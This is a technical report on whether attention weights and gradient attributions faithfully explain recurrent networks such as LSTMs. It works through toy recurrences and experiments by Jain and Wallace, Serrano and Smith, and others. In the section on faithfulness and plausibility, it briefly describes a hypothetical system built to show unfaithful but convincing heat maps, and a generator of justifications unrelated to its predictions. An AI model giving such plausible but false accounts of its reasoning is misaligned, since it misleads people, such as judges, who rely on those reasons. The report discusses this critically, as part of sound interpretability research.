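# Attention weights and gradient attributions as explanations of recurrent sequence models

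## What should an explanation of a recurrent model show?

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one position at a time and keeps information about what it has read in a vector of numbers called the hidden state. Each position is a time step, such as a word in a film review, a sensor reading, or a visit in a patient's record. Engineers have built these networks to translate text, recognise speech and handwriting, and classify documents. The numbers in the hidden state have no labels, so a person who sees the inputs and the prediction cannot tell which time steps the prediction depended on.

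Explanation methods give each time step a score, which researchers usually display as a heat map over the sequence. The two best-known kinds of score are based on attention weights, which some networks compute while making a prediction, and gradients, the derivatives of the output with respect to the inputs. Other methods divide the output among the inputs, or remove inputs and record how the output changes. The scores often disagree, and nobody can determine which are wrong without first defining what a correct score should show.

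### The hidden state and its gates

A simple recurrent network starts from a hidden state of zeros and updates it at each time step t:

h_t = tanh(W x_t + U h_(t−1))

Here x_t is the input vector at step t. W and U are weight matrices that the network learns in training and applies unchanged at every step, and tanh squashes each component to between −1 and 1. A final layer turns the last hidden state into a prediction. In *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling*, Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014) explain the weakness of this design, which is that the network replaces its whole hidden state at every step. Information from an early input lasts only if it survives every later update.

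The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, adds a second vector, the memory cell c_t, and controls it with gates. A gate is a number between 0 and 1 that the model computes and that scales how much of a signal passes. In the form that Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, describe as the most common, one time step consists of six calculations:

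- Input gate: i_t = σ(W_i x_t + U_i h_(t−1) + b_i)
- Forget gate: f_t = σ(W_f x_t + U_f h_(t−1) + b_f)
- Output gate: o_t = σ(W_o x_t + U_o h_(t−1) + b_o)
- New content: g_t = tanh(W_g x_t + U_g h_(t−1) + b_g)
- Memory cell: c_t = f_t ⊙ c_(t−1) + i_t ⊙ g_t
- Hidden state: h_t = o_t ⊙ tanh(c_t)

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) keeps every gate between 0 and 1, and the b terms are learned constants. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two vectors component by component, so each component of the memory has its own gates. The forget gate sets how much of the old memory stays, the input gate how much new content enters, and the output gate how much of the memory the rest of the network receives. The original LSTM had no forget gate. In *LSTM*, Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015) compared eight variants of the design in 5,400 runs on speech, handwriting and music, and found that the forget gate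 and the output activation (the tanh in the last line) were its most critical parts.

Repeatedly substituting the equation for the memory cell into itself turns c_t into a sum over all the time steps so far. The term for step j is the content g_j written at that step, times the input gate at step j, times every forget gate since. *Long Short-Term Memory as a Dynamically Computed Element-wise Weighted Sum* (2018) takes its title from this form. If the forget gate stays at 0.9, content from ten steps back keeps 0.9^10, or about 35 percent, of its size. These weights are hard to read directly as an explanation because each component of the memory has its own weight, and because both the gates and the content g_j depend on the previous hidden state, so what the network writes at step j depends on earlier inputs as well as on x_j.

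The gated recurrent unit (GRU) is a simpler variant of the LSTM without a separate memory cell. It uses one update gate z_t to set the balance between the old state h_(t−1) and the new content h̃_t: h_t = (1 − z_t) ⊙ h_(t−1) + z_t ⊙ h̃_t. An encoder is the part of a model that turns inputs into hidden states. A bidirectional encoder runs a second network from the end of the sequence to its start and joins the two hidden states at each position.

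Real LSTMs have hundreds of components and are hopeless to follow by hand. The recurrence below has a single number for its hidden state:

h_t = 0.5 h_(t−1) + x_t

It behaves like a memory cell whose forget gate is always 0.5 and input gate 1, with no squashing function. From a starting state of 0, the inputs 4, 1, 1, 1 give the states 4, 3, 2.5 and 2.25. The last state is 0.125 × 4 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 + 1 × 1, or 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.5 + 1.

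### Attention over hidden states

A model that predicts from the last hidden state alone has to store all the relevant information in one vector. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) introduced attention to remove this bottleneck in translation, where recurrent networks did badly on long sentences. The paper's model keeps the hidden states of all positions in the source sentence and computes a new weighted average of them for each word of the translation. On an English-to-French test, it scored 26.75 BLEU (a measure of overlap with human translations), compared with 17.82 for a similar network without attention.

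A classifier needs only one such average per text. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, set the calculation out in a form that covers most of the models in the later debate:

1. The encoder, typically a bidirectional LSTM, turns the words into hidden states h_1, …, h_T.
2. A small learned function gives each state a score, e_t = v · tanh(W_1 h_t + W_2 Q). The query Q is, for example, the encoded question in a question-answering task.
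3. The softmax function turns the scores into attention weights, α_t = exp(e_t) / Σ_k exp(e_k), which are positive and sum to 1. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.
4. The model forms the weighted average h_α = Σ_t α_t h_t and computes the prediction from it, ŷ = σ(θ · h_α), where θ holds more learned weights.

When the input is a single text, there is no query, so the term W_2 Q either drops out or becomes another learned constant.

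Attention weights look like importance scores because each position gets one, all are positive, and their total is fixed. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio plotted them as a grid of source words against translated words, and the pattern made sense. For "European Economic Area", the strong weights ran in reverse order, as the French "zone économique européenne" requires. In *Is Attention Explanation?*, a survey of the controversy that followed, Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022) cite several papers from 2015 to 2018 that used the weights to explain what a network had done.

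### One number per time step

Anyone who shows a heat map is claiming that some parts of the input mattered more than others to the model's decision, as Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) explain in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. They also identify, but do not endorse, a usually unstated assumption that the parts contribute independently of one another. Arras and colleagues make the claim more exact for classifiers. A word's score measures its importance for or against one chosen class in one particular text, so the same word can have a different score in another text or for another class.

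The independence assumption easily fails in language. In "not good", the word "not" acts on "good", and two separate numbers cannot record that. In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) prefer scores of this kind to attention weights, but for reasons like this they accept that a bag of per-word scores is an explanation "only in a very narrow sense".

Gradients and most attribution methods return a number for every component or channel of the input at each time step. A word enters the network as an embedding, a vector of perhaps a few hundred components, and a time step of sensor data may hold temperature, pressure and humidity. Someone has to combine the scores within each step into one, and the way they do it can change how the steps rank. Suppose the two components of step A score +3 and −3, and those of step B score +1 and +1. Adding the scores ranks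 B first, with 2 against 0, but adding their absolute values ranks A first, with 6 against 2.

| Reduction | Step A | Step B | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0 | 2 | opposing components cancel |
| Euclidean norm | 4.24 | 1.41 | the sign |
| Sum of absolute values | 6 | 2 | the sign |

The sum suggests that the model ignored step A, while the norm and the absolute values suggest that A is the more important of the two steps. However, only the sum guarantees that the step scores add up to the output whenever the component scores do.

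Papers differ in how they reduce a word's gradient to a single "gradient" score. Arras and colleagues square the norm of the gradient. Jain and Wallace differentiate the output with respect to the entry that marks which word stands at a position, then take the absolute value. By the chain rule, that derivative equals the dot product of the gradient and the word's embedding, which others call gradient times input, so Jain and Wallace report the absolute value of gradient times input. Their score for leaving a word out is a distance between two predictions, so it also doesn't show in which direction the prediction moved.

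An experiment by Arras and colleagues suggests how much losing the sign matters. They took film-review sentences that a bidirectional LSTM had misclassified and deleted up to three words from each, starting with the words that had the lowest scores for the correct class. If low scores mark words that counted against the correct class, deleting them should correct some of the errors. On a scale where random deletion is 0 and deletion guided by a brute-force removal score is 100, gradient times input reached 31 and the squared gradient norm reached −18, worse than random deletion. The squared norm is never negative, so its lowest values mark words that hardly matter, such as stop words, and cannot identify words that counted against the correct class.

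The same paper also averages signed scores over 213 two-word phrases that the model classified as negative, each consisting of a negation followed by a positive word. With a method that divides the output among the inputs, the negation averaged +2.5 towards the negative class and the positive word −1.4. Without the signs, the scores would show that both words affected the output, but not that their effects were opposed.

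Units also matter for sensor data. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), a study of networks in geoscience, notes that a sensitivity has units of output per unit of input, while a contribution has units of output. If the output is millimetres of rain, the contributions of temperature and pressure are both in millimetres, so adding them makes sense. Their gradients are in millimetres per degree and millimetres per hectopascal, so a sum or norm of the two is meaningless until the inputs are put on a common scale. The ranking of time steps then depends partly on that rescaling.

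### Faithful and plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish plausibility from faithfulness, which papers on explanation had often conflated. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. When an explanation gives each time step a score, faithfulness means that the scores reflect what the computation depended on.

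An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, even in the four-step recurrence. Someone asked which of the inputs 4, 1, 1, 1 did most to produce the final state of 2.25 would naturally guess the 4. A heat map that highlights the 4 would therefore be plausible, but it would be wrong, because three halvings have cut that input's contribution to 0.5, while the last input contributes 1. Highlighting the last input would be faithful, though most people would probably find it odd to single out one of three identical 1s.

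Jacovi and Goldberg describe a system deliberately designed to give unfaithful explanations. Its heat map highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users learn to trust the model when the heat map looks sensible, and their decisions improve, even though no heat map shows how the model reached its prediction. A less contrived case is a component that has learned from human-written explanations to produce a sentence justifying each prediction. It can become very good at writing convincing sentences, with no guarantee that they have anything to do with the prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg consider plausible but unfaithful explanations potentially the worst case when much is at stake. For example, a judge might see a prediction of reoffending together with reasons for it and assume the model's prediction was based on those reasons.

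An implausible explanation can still be faithful to the model. Bibal and colleagues report work by Mohankumar and colleagues in which LSTMs with attention put much of their weight on punctuation. The weights might misrepresent a sensible model, but it could equally be that the model relies on punctuation and the weights represent it accurately. The heat map alone can't show which is true. Mohankumar and colleagues judged the weights unfaithful because of a separate experiment, in which they permuted the weights and saw little change in the output. Jacovi and Goldberg argue more generally that human opinion of an explanation measures its plausibility and should play no part in a test of faithfulness.

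Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that strict faithfulness is attainable. An explanation is an approximation, so it must differ from the model on some inputs, and a critic who looks for such inputs will find them. Bibal and colleagues add that if only faithfulness mattered, the best explanation would be the network itself, which nobody can read. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore ask for degrees of faithfulness, measured for particular models, tasks and regions of the input. That seems right for scores per time step, which lose information by reducing a long nonlinear computation to a row of numbers.

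### Three senses of "the model used this input"

Even a graded notion of faithfulness needs a fact for the score to be faithful to, and "what the computation depended on" can mean at least three things. The output may be sensitive to the input, so that a small change in the input would change it. The output may need the input, so that it would differ if the input were absent. Or the input may account for a share of the output, with the shares of all inputs adding up to the whole. The four-step recurrence gives these values for its final state of 2.25:

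| Sense | x_1 = 4 | x_2 = 1 | x_3 = 1 | x_4 = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity: change in h_4 per unit change in the input | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Removal: fall in h_4 when the input becomes 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Share of h_4 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |

The first input matters least when measured by sensitivity, but it matters twice as much as the second when measured by removal or by share. Sensitivity does not account for the size of the input. If the first reading had been 400, its sensitivity would still be 0.125, although it would supply 50 units of the final state.

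*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a model that predicts capital in ten years as 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another. Someone with one more unit to invest needs the sensitivities, 1.05 and 10, and should choose the second investment. But if the investor had put 1,000 into the first and 10 into the second, the first would contribute 1,050 of the final capital and the second only 100. Sensitivity and contribution are both correct answers, but they rank the investments in opposite orders.

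Removal and share agree in the table because the recurrence only scales and adds, and because "absent" and "contributes nothing" both mean an input of 0. In neural networks the output can flatten out as an input grows, and then the senses give different answers. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) describes a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 for larger inputs. At an input of 2 the gradient is 0, but removing the input by setting it to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

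If the same function acts on the sum of two inputs, each equal to 1, the sensitivities are still 0, and the removal scores are now 0 too, because either input alone is enough to hold the output at 1. The shares must still add up to 1, so by symmetry each input gets 0.5. A review that contains both "awful" and "dreadful" can have this effect on a classifier. With multiplication, the removal scores add up to more than the output. If the output is the product of 0.5 and 4, removing either factor reduces it from 2 to 0, so each factor has a removal score of 2, and the two scores add up to twice the output. This can happen in an LSTM, which multiplies a gate by a signal three times in every time step.

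One difficulty with shares is that they are always relative to some reference, even if the person reporting them hasn't named one. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* contrasts sensitivity with contribution using the function Y = sin(X_1) + cos(X_2). When both inputs are 0, the output is 1. The sensitivities are 1 for X_1 and 0 for X_2, but the terms of the sum are 0 for X_1 and 1 for X_2, so the other input now looks like the one that matters. Measured against a reference input of 0, the usual stand-in for "no information", neither input has contributed anything, because neither differs from the reference.

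The methods differ in which of these they measure. Gradients measure sensitivity, and leave-one-out scores measure the effect of removing an input by comparing the output with and without it. Relevance propagation and integrated gradients are both meant to give shares. Relevance propagation passes the output score backwards through the network layer by layer, while integrated gradients average the gradient along a path from the reference input. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) uses the word "attribution" only for methods whose shares must add up to the quantity being explained. Gradient times input approximates a share. It is exact in the recurrence above but has no guarantee of accuracy when the network is nonlinear.

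Much of the literature uses two categories where this report uses three. Ancona and colleagues contrast local methods with global ones, which give the marginal effect of an input against a reference, and they count removal among the global methods. Bastings and Filippova draw much the same line between sensitivity and what they call saliency. The third category matters little for a model that is close to linear. For two redundant words, or for a gate and its signal, it determines whether a score of 0 means "irrelevant" or "replaceable".

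Recent evidence suggests that the families will not converge on a single answer as models improve. In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) trained a network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that serve as a standard small model of chaotic behaviour. They used the equations to compute separate references for sensitivity and contribution, independently of the network. They concluded that the families answer distinct questions and do not approximate one true explanation. The families differed most sharply in the sign of the influence, which a sum of absolute values discards. Although the network explained 99.99 percent of the variance in its test data, its explanation scores could differ most from the physical references where its forecasts were best. However, the network was feed-forward, not recurrent. The references also describe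 the physics rather than the network, so a gap may reflect what the network learned as much as any fault in the explanation method.

Attention weights alone fit none of the three senses. A weight is a hidden state's share in an average of hidden states, and it leaves out both how large the state is and what the final layer does with it. The hidden state at a word's position also contains information about other words. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio wrote that each state in their encoder holds information about the whole sentence, with a strong focus on the nearby words.

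## Why can the attention on a word differ from the word's effect?

Information from one input spreads into the hidden states of other positions, which is called context mixing. As a result, the attention weight on a position can overstate or understate how much the word there contributes.

This happens even in the four-step recurrence, h_t = 0.5 h_(t−1) + x_t, where the inputs 4, 1, 1, 1 gave the hidden states 4, 3, 2.5 and 2.25. Suppose that an attention layer gives these states the weights 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7, and that the output is the weighted average itself:

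0.1 × 4 + 0.1 × 3 + 0.1 × 2.5 + 0.7 × 2.25 = 2.525

A heat map of the weights would make the last time step look seven times as important as any other. But every state is a sum of scaled inputs, so the output divides exactly among the inputs. The first input reaches the output through all four states, the last input through only one:

| Input | Through h_1 | Through h_2 | Through h_3 | Through h_4 | Total | Share of output | Attention weight |
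|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x_1 = 4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.35 | 1.05 | 42% | 0.1 |
| x_2 = 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.175 | 0.325 | 13% | 0.1 |
| x_3 = 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 18% | 0.1 |
| x_4 = 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 28% | 0.7 |

The first input contributes the largest share of the output with an attention weight of only 0.1, while the last input contributes 28 percent with a weight of 0.7. The last hidden state supplies most of the output, 1.575 out of 2.525, but more than half of that amount came from earlier inputs.

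The first input contributes the most partly because it is large. Without mixing, each state would equal its own input, and the first input would supply 31 percent of the output and the last 54 percent. With mixing but all four inputs equal to 1, the last input would still contribute the most, at 40 percent. Reversing the ranking here therefore requires both the mixing and the large first input, although mixing alone reduces the last input's share to 40 percent, from a weight of 70 percent.

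### Context mixing in trained networks

Information in this recurrence spreads only to later positions, but in a bidirectional encoder it also spreads to earlier ones. Tutek and Šnajder (2020) point out in *Staying True to Your Word* that an attention weight in such a model applies to a word in its context, not to the word alone.

Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021), in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, measured how much the hidden states of text classifiers mix information from different words. For each hidden state of a bidirectional LSTM, they computed how sensitive the length of the state vector was to each input word, and then the entropy of those sensitivities, scaled to run from 0 to 1. A value of 0 means that only one word influences the state, and 1 means that all words influence it equally. The averages were 0.71 for long film reviews, 0.75 for newsgroup posts and 0.93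 for single sentences from film reviews. In a 20-word sentence, equal influence from about 16 words would give a value of 0.93.

They also compared the ranking of positions by attention weight with the ranking by gradient, using a rank correlation on which 1 means perfect agreement. With gradients taken with respect to the hidden states, the correlation was between 0.77 and 0.80 on the three datasets. With gradients taken with respect to the words, it was only between 0.24 and 0.36, in line with the weak correlations that Jain and Wallace had reported. Some of the agreement for hidden states is expected, because the gradient with respect to a state includes that state's attention weight as a factor. But leave-one-out scores, which don't use gradients, also agreed better with attention for states (0.49 to 0.79) than for words (0.17 to 0.35).

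Meister and colleagues made the attention sharper by replacing softmax with sparsemax, which can set weights to exactly 0. The gradient correlation rose to 0.97 or 0.98 for the hidden states but stayed between 0.25 and 0.45 for the words. A sparse heat map can therefore highlight a few influential hidden states without showing which words were influential.

Researchers had already found attention on the wrong word in machine translation. Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, compared attention weights with the output of a conventional program that matches each translated word to its source. From English to German, the source word with the most attention matched the program's choice 77.2 percent of the time. The rate was between 72.5 and 78.0 percent for four other language pairs, but only 14.9 percent from German to English. In the sentence they show,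 all the attention is off by one position. The translations were still good, and Koehn and Knowles knew of no intuitive explanation for the mismatch.

An off-by-one pattern would be harmless if the encoder had carried each word's information into the neighboring state. That is plausible for a recurrent encoder, though the experiment doesn't establish it. The matching program is also an imperfect standard because, as Koehn and Knowles say, a network translating a verb may have good reason to attend to the subject and object as well.

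### What the weight leaves out

An attention weight alone doesn't measure the effect of a hidden state, let alone that of a word, because it leaves out the state's length and direction. For example, a weight of 0.7 on a vector close to zero adds almost nothing to the average. The same problem arises in transformers.

A state's direction determines whether it counts for or against a class. When the final layer computes θ · h_α from the weighted average h_α, state t adds α_t (θ · h_t) to the score before the last squashing function. If θ · h_t is negative, the state counts against the class, and a larger attention weight makes it count more heavily against it. Suppose two states have weights 0.6 and 0.4, and θ · h_t is −1 for the first and +4 for the second. The total is −0.6 + 1.6 = 1, so the model predicts the positive class even though the state with more attention counts against that class.

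Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, tested whether the sign of an explanation's score matches the input's effect on the prediction. They removed the input that the explanation ranked highest and recorded whether the model's confidence in its prediction moved in the direction the sign implied. Attention weights are always positive, so they counted the weights as wrong whenever removal raised the confidence. They ran the test on nine datasets, with LSTM and convolutional encoders for text and several models that answer questions about images. Raw attention was among the worst of the nine methods.

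Multiplying each attention weight by its gradient greatly reduced these errors. The gradient is the derivative of the output with respect to the weight, treating the weight as an adjustable number. For the linear final layer it equals θ · h_t, so attention times gradient is α_t (θ · h_t), which is exactly what the state adds to the score. In the two-state example, the products are −0.6 and +1.6. They account for the state's length and direction, which the weight alone leaves out.

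Multiplying attention by the gradient does not correct for context mixing. In the four-step recurrence, where the output is the average itself, this product gives the four positions 0.4, 0.3, 0.25 and 1.575. These values are correct as contributions of the hidden states but badly wrong as contributions of the inputs. They attribute 62 percent of the output to the last input, which supplied 28 percent.

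A word can also affect the output by changing the attention weights, and neither score covers this route. The weights are computed from the hidden states, so changing a word changes both. Suppose two states would push the output by +2 and −2, and their attention scores are equal, so each has a weight of 0.5 and the output is 0. If an earlier "but" raises the second state's attention score by 1, softmax changes the weights to 0.27 and 0.73, and the output falls to −0.92. The state at "but" could still have a weight near 0. The four-step example avoids this effect only because its weights are fixed.

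### Removing hidden states from the average

*Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) is the most direct test of whether attention weights at least rank the hidden states correctly. Jain and Wallace, working at the same time, compared the weights with the importance of the input words. Serrano and Smith tested a weaker claim by setting the encoder aside and examining only the hidden states that the attention layer averages.

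They took a trained classifier, set one or more attention weights to 0, and rescaled the remaining weights to sum to 1 again. Then they ran the final layer on the new average and compared the predictions. Without the rescaling, the average would have shrunk towards zero in a way that never occurred in training.

Because the test rescales the remaining weights, removing state i changes the average by α_i / (1 − α_i) × (h_α − h_i), so the effect depends on how much the state differs from the average. In the four-step example, removing the last state leaves the other three with a weight of one third each, and the output rises from 2.525 to 3.17, although the removed state had supplied most of the original output. If all the states were identical, removing any one of them would change nothing, however large its weight.

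The models classified Yahoo Answers text by topic or predicted ratings from IMDB, Amazon and Yelp reviews, with five or ten classes. Some were hierarchical attention networks, which average the words of each sentence and then average the sentences. The others were flat, with one attention layer over all the words. Serrano and Smith removed items only at the last attention layer, so an item is a sentence in the hierarchical models and a word in the flat ones.

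When they removed a single item, the one with the highest weight nearly always had more effect on the output probabilities than one chosen at random. In the exceptions, the two usually had similar weights. But the difference in effect was often close to 0 even when the weights differed by as much as 0.4. The table shows how often Serrano and Smith saw the predicted class change in the hierarchical models with a recurrent encoder, as a percentage of test documents:

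| Removals that changed the class | Yahoo | IMDB | Amazon | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the top-weighted item | 8.7 | 12.2 | 7.6 | 8.9 |
| Only the random item | 1.3 | 1.4 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| Either one | 0.5 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| Neither | 89.6 | 84.2 | 87.1 | 87.7 |

Attention carries some information, since cases where only removing the top-weighted item changed the decision were roughly three to nine times as common as cases where only removing the random item did. Yet in 84.2 to 89.6 percent of documents, neither removal changed the decision. The average document had between 4 and 16 sentences, so the top-weighted sentence was one of a fairly small number.

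Researchers still use this test. *CVTA (2026)*, which describes an attention model for irregular time series, reports masking the three variables with the most attention and, separately, the three with the least. Masking the least attended variables barely changed the prediction error, and the paper counts this as evidence that the weights are faithful. The evidence is weak because if three weights are close to 0, removing them and rescaling the rest can hardly change the average, whether or not the other weights are in the right order.

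Serrano and Smith wanted a stricter test for cases in which removing one item does nothing. They removed items in ranked order, starting from the top, until the predicted class changed. With a good ranking, this should take few removals. Ideally, they would have compared attention with the smallest set of items whose removal changes the decision, but finding that set means trying every subset. They instead compared attention with three other rankings: a random order, the gradient of the winning class's probability with respect to each attention weight, and attention times that gradient. If another ranking consistently changes the decision with fewer removals, attention has not identified the items that the decision depended on.

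Removing words in order of attention usually changed the model's decision after fewer removals than removing them in random order, but it often took clearly more removals than following the gradient ranking. In 10 of the 16 models with an encoder, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than attention on more than half of the test documents. In all 16, there were at least 1.6 times as many documents where the gradient ranking needed fewer removals as documents where attention did. Ranking words by attention times gradient often took slightly fewer removals than ranking them by the gradient alone.

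The gradient alone is no better than attention at identifying the single most important item. In 14 of 24 models, removing its top-ranked item changed fewer decisions than removing the item with the most attention. This makes sense because the gradient can be largest for a state whose weight is almost 0, and removing such a state has almost no effect. Attention times gradient doesn't have this weakness, and in every model, removing its top item changed more decisions than removing attention's. Serrano and Smith used these rankings to show that smaller sets existed, without treating any ranking as the truth.

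### The reach of the encoder

In the flat models with a recurrent encoder, a surprisingly large fraction of the words had to be removed before the decision changed, whichever ranking set the order of removal. These models often average over hundreds of words, and softmax usually gives only a few of them substantial weight. The model could lose all of those few and still predict the same class from the rest.

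One possible reason is that documents repeat information. Serrano and Smith give the example of a question about sport in which several sentences would each be enough to identify the topic. Removing one of them would have little effect, just like removing "awful" from a review that also contains "dreadful". They thought this probably explained part of their result, but it can't explain why the result changed with the encoder.

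They had trained three versions of each model. The recurrent version used GRUs that ran over the whole sequence in both directions, the convolutional version combined each item with at most two neighbours on either side, and the third had no encoder before the tested attention layer. In the flat models, decisions changed much sooner with the convolutional encoder than with the recurrent one, and soonest with no encoder. The documents contained the same amount of repetition in every case, but the versions differed in how far information about one word could spread before the attention layer. If a recurrent encoder copies the evidence from a few telling words into many hidden states, removing the states at those words leaves many copies in the other states.

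The difference was much weaker in the hierarchical models. This also fits, because a convolution can reach most positions in a document of six sentences, so the two encoders mix information across sentences to almost the same extent. Without an encoder, attention ranked the items about as well as the gradient or better, although attention times gradient often still did better.

The models without an encoder also changed their decisions more readily under the random order, which weakens the comparison. Serrano and Smith read this as a sign of more brittle decisions, especially on Amazon reviews. These models were 3 to 6 percentage points less accurate than the flat recurrent ones. So the number of removals doesn't measure the quality of attention alone, and comparing rankings within one model is safer.

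Tutek and Šnajder tested whether the hidden states at different words hold copies of the same information. With a linear final layer, the score for a class is the attention-weighted average of the scores that each hidden state would produce on its own. They therefore passed the states of a bidirectional LSTM through the final layer one at a time, as if each had all the attention. In an example sentence, most states gave nearly the same probability as the full model, including those at words irrelevant to the decision. Tutek and Šnajder call the cause of this agreement "lateral information leakage". When the states agree, changing the attention weights hardly changes the prediction.

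The amount of leakage varied with the data. For texts that the model classified correctly, a single state gave an average probability of 0.89 for news articles and 0.71 for sentences from film reviews, on a scale where 0.5 is undecided. The average was only 0.63 for full-length film reviews and 0.57 for hospital discharge summaries, which run to nearly 2,000 words. Many states in long documents were therefore close to neutral, so the prediction depended more on the attention weights.

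One could still object that removing a hidden state is not the same as removing a word. In the four-step example, the first state carries only 0.4 of the first input's contribution of 1.05, and the remaining 0.65 travels through the other states. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, repeated the comparison by deleting the words themselves from the input. The table gives the average percentage of words that they had to delete before the predicted class changed, over five datasets and two kinds of attention. A multi-layer perceptron processes each word separately, so it does no mixing:

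| Encoder | Attention | Gradient | Attention times gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-layer perceptron | 41% | 21% | 17% |
| Convolutional | 45% | 30% | 27% |
| LSTM | 56% | 44% | 44% |
| GRU | 57% | 46% | 43% |

Recurrent encoders again needed the most deletions. Attention times gradient reduced the number by more than half for the perceptron, but by only about a quarter or less for the LSTM and GRU. This is expected of a score that corrects for the length and direction of the hidden states but can't correct for mixing. The percentages also depend on how the models respond to texts with missing words, which they weren't trained on.

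All of these removal experiments used text classifiers, where a change of class is rare and meaningful. Serrano and Smith warn that the same test would be too coarse for translation or language modelling, where there are thousands of possible next words and almost any removal might change which one is chosen. They also counted an item as important only if it supported the winning class, so a state that mainly raised the probability of the runner-up would not count, however strongly it affected the output.

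## If other attention weights give the same prediction, do the weights explain anything?

Another way to test attention weights is to keep every hidden state and change only the weights. Jain and Wallace did this with trained networks in 2019 and often got almost the same prediction from very different weights. In one example, a model gives a scathing film review a 0.01 probability of being positive, and the word "waste" stands out in its attention. When they moved the weights to other words, notably "was", the probability stayed at 0.01. A heat map of the new weights would suggest that the model based its decision on "was".

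Jain and Wallace concluded that nobody should use attention heat maps to show which words were responsible for a prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) disputed much of their reasoning in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They first set out their objections in a blog post, and Jain and Wallace revised their paper after the online discussion that followed.

### Agreement with other measures

Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain predictions faithfully, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should produce a different prediction. They tested both conditions on the same models.

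Seven of their tasks were two-way classifications. The texts were sentences from film reviews, full film reviews, tweets about drug side effects, newsgroup posts on hockey or baseball, news articles on business or world affairs, and two sets of hospital discharge summaries, one for diabetes and one for acute or chronic anaemia. The other tasks were question answering, on CNN articles and short artificial stories, and natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither.

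For each text, they ranked the words by attention weight and compared this ranking with one from gradients and one from leave-one-out scores. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is based on how many pairs of words two rankings put in the same order. It is 1 if the rankings agree on every pair and 0 if they agree on half. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.37 means agreement on 68.5 percent of pairs, and 0.65 means 82.5 percent. The table gives the average correlations with attention, as a range where the average differed between predicted classes. The averaging encoder passes each word separately through one small layer, so each word's state contains no information about the other words.

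| Dataset | Gradient, bidirectional LSTM | Gradient, averaging encoder | Leave-one-out, bidirectional LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences (SST) | 0.38–0.40 | 0.69 | 0.33–0.34 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.30–0.31 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.05–0.14 |
| AG News | 0.35–0.42 | 0.75–0.77 | 0.32–0.35 |
| Diabetes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.68 | 0.38–0.44 |
| Anaemia | 0.42–0.43 | 0.81 | 0.42–0.44 |
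| Questions on CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| Language inference (SNLI) | 0.36–0.42 | 0.53–0.59 | 0.43–0.44 |

Attention weights agreed weakly with gradients in the LSTM on every dataset, and much more strongly in the averaging encoder. Jain and Wallace suspected that this was because the LSTM's hidden states mix in information from other words. Some of the agreement in the averaging encoder is expected, because without mixing, a word's gradient contains its attention weight as a factor. Leave-one-out scores don't have this complication, and they also agreed better with attention in the averaging encoder than in the LSTM, by about 0.375 on average.

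Most words in a long text may be irrelevant, so their ranking is arbitrary and could lower τ whatever the method. Jain and Wallace replied that this noise should also have lowered the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out scores. In the LSTM, those two agreed with each other better than either agreed with attention, by more than 0.2 on average, except in language inference. They acknowledged that attention might agree well with the other measures on the most important words, which τ over the whole text would not show.

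Wiegreffe and Pinter found this part of the paper convincing. Others later rejected the condition itself. Bibal and colleagues report that Neely and colleagues (2021) found only slight agreement among several established explanation methods and concluded that a good method need not agree with the others.

### How different weights can give one prediction

Recall that a linear final layer gives a class the score Σ_t α_t s_t, where s_t is the score that hidden state t would produce alone. Suppose three states would produce scores of 2, 1 and 0. Very different weights can then give the same total:

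| Weights | On the state with score 2 | On the state with score 1 | On the state with score 0 | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.3 |
| Alternative A | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 1.3 |
| Alternative B | 0.65 | 0 | 0.35 | 1.3 |

The middle state has most of the attention in alternative A and none in alternative B. In a text of T words, the weights must satisfy only two equations, one for their sum and one for the score, so T − 2 of them are free as long as none becomes negative. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that an average IMDB review has 179 weights, while a two-way prediction is a single number, so they were not surprised that Jain and Wallace found alternatives. But it takes an experiment to show how far the alternatives can be from the model's own weights.

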